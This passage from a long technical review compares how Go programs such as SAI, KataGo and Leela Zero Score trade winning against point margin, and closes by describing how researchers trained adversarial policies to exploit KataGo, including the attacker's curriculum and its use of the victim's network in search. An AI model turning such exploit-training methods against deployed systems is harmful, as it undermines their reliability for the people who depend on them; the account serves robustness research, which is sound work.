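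Milder settings increased SAI's margin with little or no drop in its win rate. With λ = 0.5, μ = 0 and the 50 per cent threshold, SAI won 97.7 per cent of its games as White against W3, compared with 97.2 per cent for the ordinary search, and its margin rose by 10.2 points. When SAI played itself, the same λ and μ with the 70 per cent threshold added 7.6 points to the margin as White and 4.4 as Black, while the win rate fell by 3.0 and 2.5 percentage points respectively.

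In the 2020 conference version of their work, Morandin and colleagues found that every gain in margin was statistically significant but those last two losses of strength were not. However, the standard error of a difference between two win rates near 67 per cent, with 600 games each, is about 2.7 percentage points, so a real loss of several points could easily have gone undetected. The calculation also treats all 600 games as equivalent, although the three networks behaved quite differently.

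The threshold helps only if SAI correctly evaluates whether it is ahead. If the network misreads a fight and overestimates its chance of winning, SAI will start to play for extra points when it should still be playing to secure the win.

### Handicap games

SAI was also designed to play sensibly with a handicap. In the first test, the strong networks played with ordinary settings and an increasingly unfavourable komi. Averaged over both colours, they beat W3 in 97 per cent of even games, 94 per cent with a 2-point handicap, 84 per cent with 4 points, 64 per cent with 6 and 16 per cent with 8. Against themselves, they won 23 per cent of games when 2 points down and 6 per cent when 6 points down.

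The team then tried the traditional handicap, in which Black starts with two stones on the board and White moves first. This gives Black a very large advantage on 9x9. With a komi of 0.5, the strong networks won only one game in total against W3, and White needed a komi of about 10.5 to make the games even.

These results show that SAI's networks can play at many different komi values, but the team ran no matching games with Leela Zero. The tests therefore can't show how much of this ability comes from SAI's win-rate curve and how much from SAI being far stronger than W3.

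The team also tested its prediction that λ above 0 would help a strong player recover against a weaker one. The strong networks played White against W3 in four very unfavourable situations. In the hardest, with two black stones on the board and a komi of 6.5, S1 and S3 each won less than 5 per cent of games with the ordinary search. With λ = 0.5, S1 won 12.0 per cent and S3 won 22.5 per cent. S2, which had done better than the others with the ordinary search, did not improve. In the other three situations the effect of λ = 0.5 was inconsistent, and raising λ to 1 never helped.

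SAI nevertheless shipped with λ = 0.5 as its default. In the forum thread *New networks Leela Zero, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence*, Vargo reported close 9x9 games between SAI and KataGo 1.2, with KataGo perhaps winning slightly more often. SAI's main author replied that users should set both λ and μ to 0 against an opponent of equal strength, and keep the default for weaker opponents and handicap games. The experiments support the advice about equal opponents better than the advice about handicap games.

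### Matches against strong human players

Professionals were still beating the best programs on 9x9 a few years earlier. According to computer-go.info, which records such matches, three professionals each beat the program Zen 2–0 in 2012, and two more did so in 2014.

In May 2019, SAI played three games at a komi of 7.5 against Hayashi Kozo, a Japanese 6-dan professional. It used S1 with 50,000 visits per move and won all three, two as Black. In the first game, Hayashi kept White's initial advantage until move 18, when he chose a natural-looking move and SAI's estimate of its chance of winning jumped to 86 per cent. SAI's analysis contained a 23-move winning line for White, which an expert judged to be beyond human players.

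The second opponent was Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur whose European rating of 2,752 was close to the 2,771 of Fan Hui, the professional who helped to develop AlphaGo. Each time SAI won, its handicap in the next game grew by two points of komi. Playing White, SAI won at komi of 7.5, 5.5 and 3.5 but lost at 1.5, a handicap of 6 points. They then swapped colours and kept the same handicap, with a komi of 13.5, and SAI won as Black by 1.5 points.

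When Oh resigned the third game, he judged that two more points would have won it. He received those two points in the fourth game and repeated his moves from the third until SAI deviated at move 16. SAI's analysis also showed that he had missed a winning sequence in the third game, so he could have won that one too.

Morandin and colleagues conclude that SAI is superhuman on 9x9. Seven wins in eight games is a small sample, and an evenly matched player would win three games in a row one time in eight. The handicap games are stronger evidence, because Oh could have won each of the last four with perfect play. At the full 6 points, each side won one game, which suggests that SAI has a large advantage but does not measure it precisely.

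The matches do not test the point-seeking search, because the team wanted to win and set λ and μ to 0. As a result, SAI gave points away. Its play became suboptimal after move 27 of the first game against Hayashi, which it won by 1.5 points, and from move 20 of the first game against Oh, which it won by 2.5 points.

### A blind comparison with Leela Zero

In July 2019, the team asked whether human judges would notice the difference between a program that seeks points and one that seeks only wins. AlphaGo was not available, so they used a strong unofficial 9x9 network for Leela Zero. Hobbyists trained such networks. In *Leela Zero on 9x9*, Pascutto (2018) credited one user with 3.2 million self-play games on a single GPU, more than twice as many as in SAI's first run.

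Leela Zero won all 200 of its games as White against W3, and S1, with λ = 1 and μ = 0, won 194 of 200. The team drew 20 wins at random from each set, shuffled them and removed the names. Two strong amateurs, ranked 4 dan and 3 dan, separately estimated each final score and looked for suboptimal moves by the winner.

They found no suboptimal moves in 18 of SAI's 20 games (90 per cent) and in 11 of Leela Zero's (55 per cent). The team's chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.013. Fisher's exact test, which is safer for such small numbers, gives about 0.03. SAI's average winning margin was 16.0 points and Leela Zero's was 6.3. In the 32 of 40 games where both judges called their scores reliable, those scores differed by only 0.8 points on average. Restricting the comparison to those games hardly changed the margins.

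Leela Zero won 359 of the 400 games that Morandin and colleagues had it play against S1 with the same point-seeking settings, an advantage of nearly 380 Elo points. Its wasted points were therefore not a sign of weakness. Its strength may have contributed to them, because a stronger program reaches a safe lead sooner and then has more moves left on which to waste points. The judges were weaker than the programs they judged, so they could recognise careless moves but would have missed subtle losses.

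The two programs also differed in their networks and training, so the blind test alone cannot show that the objective caused the difference. The fairest control would have been S1 with λ = μ = 0, but the judges saw no such games. The main experiment partly makes up for this. In it, the same three SAI networks played White against W3 and won by an average of 7.5 points with the ordinary search and 16.6 with λ = 1 and μ = 0. Only the search settings differed between these two results, yet the margins are close to the judges' figures of 6.3 for Leela Zero and 16.0 for SAI.

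## Other ways to make a program value points (2019–2024)

SAI makes its search favour points by evaluating positions at an imaginary komi. KataGo, David Wu's reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero that needs less compute, keeps the real komi and adds a second reward for the score. Wu did this to make the program more useful for analysing human games and playing with a handicap.

### KataGo's two utilities

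KataGo's search maximises a utility, a number that expresses how good a result is. In the Jane Street paper on KataGo, the utility is the sum of two parts. If x is the player's final margin after komi, the first part depends only on who wins:

u_win(x) = +1 if x > 0, and −1 if x < 0.

The second part depends on the margin:

u_score(x) = c_score × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b).

Here b is the width of the board, and x₀ is the margin at which the score utility is zero. The factor 2/π scales the arctangent, an S-shaped curve, to run from −1 to +1, so the score utility lies between −c_score and +c_score. Wu set c_score to 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's main run and to 0.4 after that, so a certain win is worth more than a certain loss, whatever the margins.

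At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the margin the network predicts from the current position, so the curve is steepest around the scores the player is likely to reach. With a weight of 0.4, an extra point there is worth about 0.028 on a 9x9 board and 0.013 on 19x19. One percentage point of winning probability is worth 0.02, so KataGo will give up about 1.4 percentage points of winning probability for one more point on 9x9, and about 0.7 on 19x19.

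Each point is worth less as the margin moves away from x₀. On a 9x9 board, the first nine points above the expected margin add 0.20 to the utility, the next nine add 0.08 and the nine after that add 0.04. Wu chose a curve that flattens so that the program would look for simple, likely gains. With a straight line, a small chance of an enormous win could outweigh a safe move, and a small chance of an enormous loss could make the program reject a good one.

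The search usually stops long before the end of a game, so the program has to estimate the score utility. For each position it evaluates, the network gives a mean and a standard deviation for the final margin. The program treats the margin as normally distributed and averages the score utility over that distribution, using a table computed in advance. On the full board, a position with a mean 10 points above x₀ has a score utility of 0.12 if the margin is certain, but only 0.08 if the standard deviation is 20 points.

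The network also predicts a probability for every possible score, but the search uses only the mean and variance, partly because this makes the search tree easier to reuse. The normal curve they define can therefore misrepresent a fight with two very different possible outcomes, as SAI's single sigmoid can. When Wu planned a new score estimate for users, he kept the old mean in the utility. He wrote in *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, under his forum name lightvector, that he was nervous about breaking the mathematics of adding the two utilities.

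### A choice between two moves

In an earlier example, a player leading by 3.5 points could choose a solid move that kept that lead or a risky one that led to a 13.5-point lead 60 per cent of the time and a 1.5-point deficit otherwise. SAI with λ = μ = 1 chose the risky move. For the same example on a 9x9 board, KataGo's formula with a weight of 0.4 and x₀ = 3.5 gives the values below. The score utilities treat each margin as exact.

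| Move | Chance of winning | Win utility | Score utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 97% | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Risky | 67% | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

The risky move's score utility is 0.6 × 0.213 − 0.4 × 0.129, or about 0.08. This is far too small to make up for the lower chance of winning, and KataGo would choose the move only if c_score were above about 3. The score utility matters much more when both moves win. If a player leads by 20 points and one move loses 5 of them, the win utilities are almost identical, but that move lowers the score utility by 0.13.

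When KataGo is behind, x₀ is negative, so reducing the deficit raises the program's utility. If it trails by 10.5 points on 9x9 and can recover 4 for certain, the gain adds about 0.11 to its utility, roughly the same as 5 percentage points of winning probability. It would therefore choose the 4 points over a trick that wins 3 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the score unchanged, but would try a trick that wins 10 per cent of the time.

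Later versions of KataGo split the score utility in two. The default settings in *gtp_example.cfg* give a weight of 0.10 to a static part and 0.30 to a dynamic part. They also move the centre of the dynamic part a fifth of the way from the expected score towards zero, so an expected lead of 20 points puts the centre at 16. A leading player is then on the flattening side of the curve, where losing points lowers utility slightly more than gaining the same number raises it. The reverse holds for a player who is behind, so the change encourages slightly more caution when ahead and slightly more risk when behind.

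The same file describes a separate adjustment for handicap games. KataGo uses the handicap or komi to infer whether it is stronger or weaker than its opponent, and biases its estimates towards safer or more aggressive play. According to the file, this greatly improves its strength in such games. By default, KataGo ignores points when deciding whether to resign. It resigns when its estimated chance of winning stays below 5 per cent for three turns, even if it is only slightly behind, but users can set a minimum points deficit.

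### Predicting points without rewarding them

KataGo's network predicts the score and its search favours moves that increase it, but a program could do the first without the second. KataGo's training loss includes terms for the final score and for the owner of each point. These terms penalise only wrong predictions, so a network that correctly predicts a 30-point loss does as well on them as one that correctly predicts a 30-point win. The search favours the win only because the win has higher utility.

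KataGo never resigns in self-play, so that every training game has a final score. Once one side's estimated chance of winning has been below 5 per cent for five turns, the program searches less, so finishing the game takes little computation, and it records fewer positions.

In Wu's shorter test runs, removing the ownership and score targets raised the computation needed to reach the same strength by 65 per cent, more than any other removal did. This figure may overstate the benefit of prediction alone, because the score utility relies on the same predictions.

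Wu and colleagues, the separate team that built the network with 41 komi outputs, ran a cleaner test by comparing four networks in 500-game matches at a fixed komi, with no reward for points. Against a network with an ordinary value output, one that also predicted ownership won 60.6 per cent of games, and one that predicted win rates at 41 komi values won 60.4 per cent. A network with both won 67.6 per cent. (The paper's table also prints 66.6 per cent for the ownership network, but its opponent won 39.4 per cent, which leaves 60.6.) Predicting finer details of the result therefore made the program stronger even though its objective was still to win. Ownership prediction hardly changed the average error of the win-rate estimates, so that error was a poor measure of the improvement in play.

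According to KataGo's notes on later methods, its newer networks also predict the search's average value and score over roughly the next 6, 16 and 50 turns. These predictions seem to speed up training slightly, probably because the near future is less noisy than the final result.

### Changing the komi during play

Dynamic komi, which Baudiš tested on older programs, makes points matter by evaluating positions as if the komi were different, without a separate reward for the score. Wu and colleagues used their 41 outputs to choose this adjusted komi directly. If the estimated win rate is outside the range from 45 to 55 per cent, the program finds the nearest komi that brings it inside. It then applies only part of the change, which on a full-size board is 97 per cent at the start of the game, half at about move 160 and 13 per cent at move 250. Estimates are more accurate late in the game,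 so there is less reason to distort them.

This method won 83.2 per cent of even games against an older version of the program, compared with 80.8 per cent without dynamic komi. That difference is well within the margin of error for 250 games. The gains were clearer in handicap games, where the program started behind, but they depended on the network. With an ordinary value output, the new method won only 10.4 per cent of four-stone games, compared with 18.4 per cent with the 41 outputs.

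An older method that moved the komi one point at a time won 9.2 per cent of four-stone games, slightly less than with no adjustment. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the method's slow response, since their network's estimates changed sharply with the komi.

### Rewarding rank instead of points

KataGo's designer had to decide how much a point is worth compared with a win. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* avoids this decision by using only a ranking of outcomes, such as large win, small win, small loss and large loss. After each game, the player's reward is the fraction of recent games in which a player on the same side did worse. A result better than 80 per cent of them earns 0.8, which the program rescales to 0.6 on a −1 to +1 scale.

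This reward adapts as the program improves. Comparing results for the same side also accounts for any advantage of moving first. If Black usually wins by a lot, a narrow Black win can fall in the lower half of Black's results and earn less than 0.5.

The network predicts the outcome, and the program looks up the current reward for it. The network can't usefully learn the reward because the reward for a given outcome changes during training. In the paper's example, the network gives a 60 per cent chance of winning in 11 moves, a 35 per cent chance of losing in 14 and a 5 per cent chance of a draw. The search value is the average of the rewards for these outcomes, weighted by probability.

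The researchers tested the method on the "opposition game", which uses two chess kings on a board three squares wide and nine long. Each player tries to reach the opponent's back row or capture the opponent's king. The second objective was to win quickly and lose slowly. The game is small enough for a program to play perfectly, so the team could compare its agents with a perfect opponent in 18-game matches. They scored these matches with a hand-tuned reward for faster wins and slower losses.

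Agents trained only on wins, losses and draws never reached a perfect score. They had trouble unlearning the habit of delaying until the game reached the 180-move limit, and in lost positions they did not hold out as long as possible. Agents trained on the hand-tuned reward learned quickly, but they had the advantage of training on the measure used in the test. The rank-based agent started more slowly because it had no earlier results to compare with, but it learned to play optimally in a similar time.

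The researchers suggested Go as a natural next step but did not test it. Speed rarely conflicts with winning in the opposition game, but margin often does in Go. Suppose that half of 100 recent games were wins, and that a narrow win ranks above 55 of them, a big win above 95 and a narrow loss above 45. One move secures the narrow win, while another leads to the big win 60 per cent of the time and the narrow loss otherwise. On the scale from −1 to +1, the safe move scores 0.11 and the gamble averages 0.52, so the program would risk a certain win by choosing the gamble.

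The paper offers an optional bonus for winning, set by a number α. A lower α widens the gap between a loss and a win. At α = 0.5, the setting used in the experiment, the formula scores the safe move at 0.30 and the gamble at 0.31. At α = 0.25, the safe move scores higher, at 0.40 against 0.20. In Go, a designer who wanted to protect wins would therefore have to choose how much weight to give winning.

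*Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems* (Pirnay, Göttl and colleagues, 2023) describes a related technique for single-player tasks. The program receives a reward that depends on whether its attempt beats a baseline from its own past results. This turns a numerical score into something like a win or a loss, the opposite of KataGo's change. The technique is meant to help AlphaZero-type programs, which can stop improving on single-player tasks when their value network predicts results poorly.

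### Maximising the "score" in AlphaZeroES

*AlphaZeroES* (Martin and Sandholm, 2024) keeps AlphaZero's network architecture and tree search but changes how the network learns. AlphaZero trains its network to predict the result and the moves the search chooses. Both targets are proxies for the designers' goal of good results when the network and search work together. *AlphaZeroES* trains the network directly on those results.

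Tree search is not differentiable, so they could not use ordinary gradient-based training for this and used evolution strategies instead. The program adds random noise to the network's parameters to make one version, subtracts the same noise from the original parameters to make another, and runs both. It then moves the parameters towards the version that did better, averaging over many such pairs.

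This method beat standard training on all five tasks tested: reaching targets on a grid, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, finding a short route through 20 cities, and two problems of choosing well-placed points. In the grid task and Sokoban, the program did better even though the prediction errors that AlphaZero minimises hardly fell. Better results therefore did not depend on good predictions, at least with the very small networks and eight search steps per move used here.

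The "score" in AlphaZeroES is the total reward in one attempt, such as the number of targets reached or the negative of the route length. None of the five tasks has an opponent, so the score is not a winning margin. A Go program rewarded only for winning would get the same total reward for every win, whatever the margin. The experiments therefore give no evidence about whether a Go program should play for points.

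### What designers choose, and what happens when a program is behind

The methods that do reward a better result than a bare win leave different decisions to the designer.

| Method | What the designer chooses | Effect when the program is behind |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic komi | The target win rate and how quickly the adjustment fades | Imaginary points make the game look close |
| SAI | λ, μ and an optional threshold | Imaginary points do the same, unless the threshold switches them off |
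| KataGo | The weight, centre and width of the score curve | Recovering points earns a limited reward, and winning keeps its full weight |
| Rank-based reward | The order of outcomes, the set of recent games and an optional bonus for winning | A smaller or slower loss earns more than a larger or quicker one |

A program that is behind may have to choose between reducing its deficit and taking a risk to win. Imaginary points can hide that choice, because a safe move that loses the real game may look like a win once those points are counted. KataGo's formula counts the real chance of winning separately, so its designer can calculate how much of that chance the program will give up for a smaller loss. With rank-based rewards, this trade-off depends on the results of recent games and can shift during training even if the designer changes nothing.

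## Leela Zero Score: training on the margin instead of the win (2022)

Leela Zero Score drops winning from the training objective, while KataGo and SAI both keep it. Pasqualini and colleagues took Leela Zero's code, made the score difference the training target instead of the win or loss, and trained the program from random play on a 9x9 board. They wanted to test the belief, which they call "folklore", that training a Go program on the score does not work. They had found neither experiments nor theory to support it. Pasqualini's doctoral thesis, *Real World Problems through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), adds a practical reason. Many Go players would like to learn from superhuman programs, but they can learn little from the final moves of a program that no longer plays for points.

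### Why the belief is puzzling

With perfect play, a player who can force a win will still win if she aims for the largest margin. The komi includes a half point, so there are no ties, and the largest margin she can guarantee is at least half a point. Any move that secures that margin therefore wins the game. A winning move doesn't always secure the largest margin, however, and may reduce a guaranteed 20.5 points to 0.5. The score target therefore captures both who wins and by how much, while the win target captures only who wins. Human players also count points during a game and still win.

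A one-point change in the count changes the score target only slightly but can reverse the win target. The usual explanation for the belief is that training on the score would be unstable because a single point can change the winner, but on its own this argument favours the score.

Training on the score penalises the square of the error, so a 20-point error adds 100 times as much to the loss as a 2-point error. The network therefore reduces its loss most by getting large fights right, even though a 2-point error can be enough to predict the wrong winner in a close game. It could have a low average error and still misjudge who is ahead in close games.

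### What the team changed in Leela Zero

The new training target is the final margin, a whole number from −81 to 81. The team divided it by 81 so that the target would still lie between −1 and +1 and they wouldn't have to rewrite the search code. The network predicts this scaled margin, and the search averages those predictions instead of the chances of winning that Leela Zero uses.

All games used a komi of 7.5, but the training target was a whole number, which suggests that it excluded komi. Including komi would not have changed the best move, because it shifts every result by the same amount. A program that maximises the margin therefore has no reason to play differently when it is half a point ahead after komi than when it is half a point behind.

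The thesis also gives the rule that replaced Leela Zero's shortcut for passing. When passing would win, the program plays the move with the highest expected score in its search tree if that score is higher than the one it would get by passing. Otherwise it passes. For example, a player who is 9 points ahead on the board plays on if the search finds a move with an expected margin of 13. With resignation also switched off, every self-play game had a final score.

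The rest of Leela Zero's design stayed largely the same, including the policy's training target and the promotion test. The networks therefore learned to predict points, but only those that won games went on to generate training data.

### The training run

Each cycle consisted of 2,000 self-play games, a round of training and a promotion match. The program started with a network of 2 residual blocks and 64 filters, and the team enlarged it whenever progress stalled:

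| Self-play games so far | Networks promoted so far | New network size |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 4 blocks, 128 filters |
| 150,000 | 25 | 8 blocks, 160 filters |
| 720,000 | 43 | 10 blocks, 192 filters |
| 908,000 | 50 | 12 blocks, 256 filters |

The team had decided in advance to stop after 40 cycles without a promotion, which happened at 1.4 million games. By then the program had trained about 700 candidates and promoted fewer than 60. It promoted a third of the candidates in the first 150,000 games, but only about one in sixteen between 150,000 and 720,000 games.

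This slowdown also limited the search, because the number of visits per self-play move increased with the number of promotions, not the number of games. It started at 100 and rose to 150, 250 and then 400, but the run ended before the scheduled increases to 600 after 63 promotions and 850 after 79. Deeper searches might have helped the program improve. In SAI's 7x7 experiments, low visit counts could leave a program stuck with the wrong opening moves.

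### How strong it became

In the calibration matches, the best network won 48 per cent of games against a SAI network rated about 3,000. It won 15.5 per cent against one rated about 3,500 but none against another with the same rating, so a rating is only a rough guide to how the network will do against a particular opponent.

Leela Zero Score needed more than ten times as many training games as SAI to reach a similar level, and it used a much larger network. The SAI networks rated just above 3,000 in the calibration panel come from generations 53 and 56 of a 690-generation run. SAI had played only about 110,000 to 120,000 games by then, probably still with a 4-block network.

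Pasqualini and colleagues put the final gap at about 1,500 Elo points. By the Elo formula, Leela Zero Score would win about one game in 5,600 against the best SAI network, but nobody played those games. The strongest SAI network in the calibration panel was rated 3,501, so the part of the gap above that rating is based on matches between SAI networks. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but Leela Zero Score was clearly much weaker.

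Most of the gap opened in the first 200,000 games, after which the two programs' rating curves are roughly parallel. At that stage both programs were still using networks much smaller than their largest, and Leela Zero Score had used no more than 250 visits per move. The later limit on its visits may explain why it stopped improving when it did, but not why it was already so far behind. Network size doesn't explain the final gap either, because Leela Zero Score's last enlargement brought no clear improvement and produced a network larger than any in SAI's first run.

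### Fifteen games against a strong amateur

Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and a co-author of the paper, played 15 games against the best network and won 14. Leela Zero Score used 400 visits per move in ten games and 20,000 in the other five, and its only win was with 20,000. This is little evidence that more search helped, because a single win would fall among those five games a third of the time even if the number of visits made no difference.

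The program played directly and aggressively, and it was clearly ahead in several of the games it lost. The team describes two kinds of error. In balanced positions, the program repeatedly tried to increase its margin instead of playing for a narrow win, and its attacks failed. It also failed to sacrifice a few stones for a better final result, and did not predict such sacrifices by its opponent.

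Only the overreaching follows naturally from the objective. A score-maximising program should play a sacrifice that leads to a better final score, so missing one is a failure to read or evaluate the position. The paper's conclusion obscures this by attributing to score-based training an inability to sacrifice points to improve the chances of winning, which is different from failing to sacrifice stones to gain points.

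The games are also limited evidence about style. Metta knew which program he was playing and how the team had trained it. He did not play an equally strong program trained on wins, so the overreaching could be common to programs at that level.

### When a player should take risks

*Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (Pasqualini, Parton and colleagues, 2022), the version of the work presented at a machine learning conference in Nassau, adds a theory of why the two objectives lead to different play. The theory uses a general two-player game in which chance replaces Go's complexity. Players who want to win should treat uncertainty differently depending on the score, and when they are losing, they should choose actions that make the final score more variable.

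A normal distribution shows why. Suppose that the final margin has an average of m points and a standard deviation, or spread, of s points. The chance of winning is

P(win) = Φ(m / s),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. A larger spread moves m / s towards zero and the chance of winning towards 50 per cent, which helps a player who expects to lose and hurts one who expects to win.

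| Expected margin | Chance of winning with a spread of 2 | Chance of winning with a spread of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points behind | 7% | 31% |
| Even | 50% | 50% |
| 3 points ahead | 93% | 69% |

The formula also gives the number of points a player should be willing to give up on average for more risk. If she expects to lose by 3 points with a spread of 2, m / s is −1.5. With a spread of 6, the ratio reaches −1.5 only at an expected loss of 9 points, so she should take the risky move even if it lowers her expected margin by almost 6 points. A player who expects to win by 3 points should refuse the same increase in spread unless it raises her expected margin above 9. A player who maximises the expected margin ignores the spread in both cases. She takes the risky move if it adds a tenth of a point on average and rejects it if it loses a tenth.

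An article in the mathematics magazine Chalkdust analyses a coin game that isolates this difference. A player flips up to 100 coins, gaining a point for each head and losing one for each tail. Every strategy has the same expected score, so a player who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer one over another. A player who wants to win, however, should stop once she has a sufficient lead and gamble heavily when she is behind, which usually leads to either a narrow win or a heavy loss.

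For example, suppose a player has 100 coins left, is 2 points behind an opponent who has finished, and stops as soon as she is a point ahead. She wins about 76 per cent of the time but loses by an average of nearly 12 points otherwise, so her expected margin is still −2.

### From games of chance to Go

Go has no element of chance, but in the conference paper the team hypothesized that a deterministic game behaves like a game of chance when the players can only approximate its values. The uncertainty then comes from evaluating positions. The team checked this idea in an AlphaZero-like program with the help of a human expert.

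A network trained on the score is uncertain when it cannot tell apart positions that lead to different results. Suppose that an attack wins 30 points in some positions and loses 10 in others, and the network cannot tell which are which. Training minimizes the squared error, so the network learns to predict the average for both. A perfect player would distinguish them, but the program treats them as a single position with a random result. The search can resolve some of these cases by reading further ahead. Until it does, the program compares averages, and the proof that the best score also wins does not apply.

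Leela Zero Score's network outputs only a predicted margin, so the program also has no way to recover how certain the lead is. A prediction of +3 could mean a 93 per cent or a 69 per cent chance of winning, depending on the spread of likely final scores. SAI's and KataGo's networks also estimate this certainty, which shows that a program can predict points without treating risky and safe leads as equal.

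The theory fits the overreaching in Metta's games, since a player with a small lead should avoid risk. It also predicts the opposite fault, steady play when behind, which the team does not mention in its account of the match. There is some evidence of that fault in SAI, which at λ = μ = 1 almost never won as Black against an ordinary copy of itself.

But risk preference during play is unlikely to account for most of a 1,500-point gap. The same setting lowered SAI's rating by about 220 Elo points, averaged over both colours. SAI's search limits the value of large wins, so a program that maximises the plain average could lose more, but much of the weakness probably arose in training. If both sides choose their moves by average margin, the policy learns to copy those choices and the value estimate is trained on the resulting games. Morandin and colleagues saw a milder version of this in SAI,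 whose networks became weaker when self-play used strong point-seeking settings.

### Other explanations for the gap

Pasqualini and colleagues conclude that their result is direct evidence of the limits of training on the score. They describe the two programs' training pipelines as the same, but the pipelines differed in many ways besides the training target.

| Feature | Leela Zero Score | SAI's first run |
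|---|---|---|
| Komi in self-play | Always 7.5 | Varied |
| Games branched from earlier ones | None | One third |
| Network input | As in Leela Zero | Adds illegal moves and last liberties |
| Promotion | 55% of 400 games | Automatic |
| Networks that generated games | Fewer than 60 | 690 |
| Highest number of visits in self-play | 400 | 850 |
| Largest network | 12 blocks, 256 filters | 8 blocks, 160 filters |
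| Learning rate | 0.02, later 0.002 | Typically 0.0001 |
| Resignation in self-play | Never | Usual |

A learning rate that is too high can prevent a network from settling. The paper's rates are 20 to 200 times SAI's typical rate, but rates are hard to compare between training set-ups, so it is unclear how much this difference matters. The thesis describes the same run but gives rates of 0.005 and 0.0005, a quarter of the paper's. It also gives 100 visits for all promotion matches, whereas in the paper the number rose with the self-play visits.

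Automatic promotion may have helped SAI early on, when the gap opened. In its first 150,000 games, Leela Zero Score replaced its network once every 6,000 games on average, about a third as often as SAI, so its training data improved more slowly. The mismatch between training and promotion could have made this worse, because a candidate that had learned to score more points without winning more often would fail promotion, and its better games would never enter the data. However, the full-size Leela Zero used the same promotion rule and became very strong.

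The extra inputs are a more plausible explanation than varied komi, because Morandin and colleagues thought they could be very beneficial. On the 7x7 board, varied komi improved SAI's estimates of the lead but did not make SAI stronger than ordinary Leela Zero networks.

The best available substitute for a control is the unofficial 9x9 Leela Zero network from SAI's blind comparison, which easily beat a strong SAI network that was playing for points. Leela Zero's design can therefore produce a very strong 9x9 player without SAI's varied komi or double value output, which makes the score target a more likely cause of the weakness. But hobbyists trained that network separately, possibly with many more games and different settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the score target.

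Leela Zero Score was also run only once, so its stall may be due to the run's settings as much as to its objective. SAI's 9x9 programs improved in both runs, but some of its 7x7 runs stalled until the team changed how it chose positions for branching.

### The effect of dividing by 81

One possible cause is that the team divided margins by 81, which makes differences in Q, the average value of a move, very small. The team reports no matching change to the exploration term U.

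Suppose one move leaves a player 1.5 points ahead after komi and another leaves her 2.5 points behind. In a program that estimates the chance of winning, with SAI's certainty parameter β at 1, the moves' values differ by about 1.48 on a scale from −1 to +1. In Leela Zero Score, they differ by 4/81, or about 0.05, a thirtieth as much. If both moves have a policy probability of 0.5 and c_puct is 1, a search of 100 visits gives the better move about 98 visits in the program that estimates the chance of winning and 62 in Leela Zero Score.

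The policy learns to copy these shares, so the first program learns a clear preference for the winning move, while the second learns to play the losing move 38 per cent of the time. The contrast is smaller early in training, when results are less certain. With β at 0.1, the win-based values differ by about 0.2, still four times the score-based difference. In lopsided positions, score-based values have the advantage because they still differ between good and bad moves, while win-based values are almost equal.

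Dividing by 81 could also have weakened the training of the value output. If an untrained network predicts 0 and the game ends with a 9-point margin, the squared error is (9/81)², or 0.012. With a win-or-loss target, the same prediction gives an error of 1. AlphaGo Zero's loss adds the value error to the policy error with equal weight. If Leela Zero Score kept that weighting, the policy error would have dominated the training of the layers the two outputs share, and the network would have been slower to learn to judge positions.

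Both problems would have been present from the first game, which fits how early the gap appeared. Neither is inherent in playing for points. Multiplying the search values by a constant has the same effect as dividing c_puct by it, and a larger weight on the value error would correct the loss. The team's results cannot separate the effect of the objective from that of this scaling.

### A cleaner experiment

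A direct test would train two versions of the same program, one on wins and one on margins, with identical inputs, komi, network sizes and rules for ending games. The number of visits would rise after a fixed number of games, so that a version that started slowly would not search less later. Both versions would promote every new network automatically. Each would need its own tuning of c_puct, the learning rate and the weight of the value error, with equal tuning budgets, because identical settings might suit one target better than the other. Several runs of each version would show how much the results vary by chance.

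A second test could separate the effects of training from those of the search objective. Researchers could take one network that predicts both the chance of winning and the margin, as KataGo does, and let the search maximise either. If the network played well for wins but badly for margins, the search objective would be causing the weakness. If a network trained on games played for margins stayed weak even when it searched for wins, the cause would be what it had learned.

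The tests should also measure margins. Leela Zero Score was trained to maximise points, but its published evaluation counts only wins. It won 48 per cent of games against the SAI network rated about 3,000. If it won those games by large margins and lost the others narrowly, it was good at its own objective, but that objective was a poor proxy for winning. If its average margin was negative, it was a weak player by either measure. SAI resigned in these matches when its estimated chance of winning fell below 1 per cent, so measuring margins would require new games played to the end.

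## Safety research on superhuman game programs (2020–2026)

The experiments described so far changed a program's objective. Safety researchers have used the same open networks to test whether a program that beats every human on average also plays reliably in the worst case. Worst-case reliability matters in systems such as self-driving cars, where one rare and severe error can outweigh thousands of good decisions. Anyone can run an open Go network on any position, play millions of games against it and test a repair on the next version, none of which outsiders could do with AlphaGo Zero.

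An adversarial policy is a player that learns to beat one particular opponent by exploiting its errors, without necessarily playing well in general. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues trained such policies against simulated humanoid robots. Those robots performed below human level, so they might have lost only because they were not very good. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023).

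### Training a player to beat KataGo

The attacker in these experiments can only place stones or pass. It can run KataGo's network on any position but has no access to the weights, and KataGo does not change in response. The team wanted a cycle like the ones that undermine Elo ratings, in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats top professionals, and human amateurs beat the attacker. A program that was simply stronger than KataGo would therefore not have counted as an attack.

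In self-play, a program's tree search uses its own network to predict both sides' moves. The attacker's search uses its own policy on its own turns and draws the replies from KataGo's policy. This models KataGo perfectly when it plays without search, but underestimates it when it plays with search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's whole search at each of KataGo's turns in the attacker's search tree, but the computation required grows in proportion to KataGo's visits. The attacker plays all its training games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves, so it does not learn to imitate its opponent.

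The attacker's network is small, with 6 blocks and 96 filters, and starts from random weights. It would have lost almost every game against KataGo at full strength, leaving few wins to learn from. Training therefore began against an early, weak KataGo network and moved to a later one whenever the attacker won more than half its games. After reaching the strongest network, the team repeatedly raised KataGo's visits, up to 131,072 per move. The attacker also learned to predict the final score and the owner of each point, so it could learn from lost games too.

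### Passing too early

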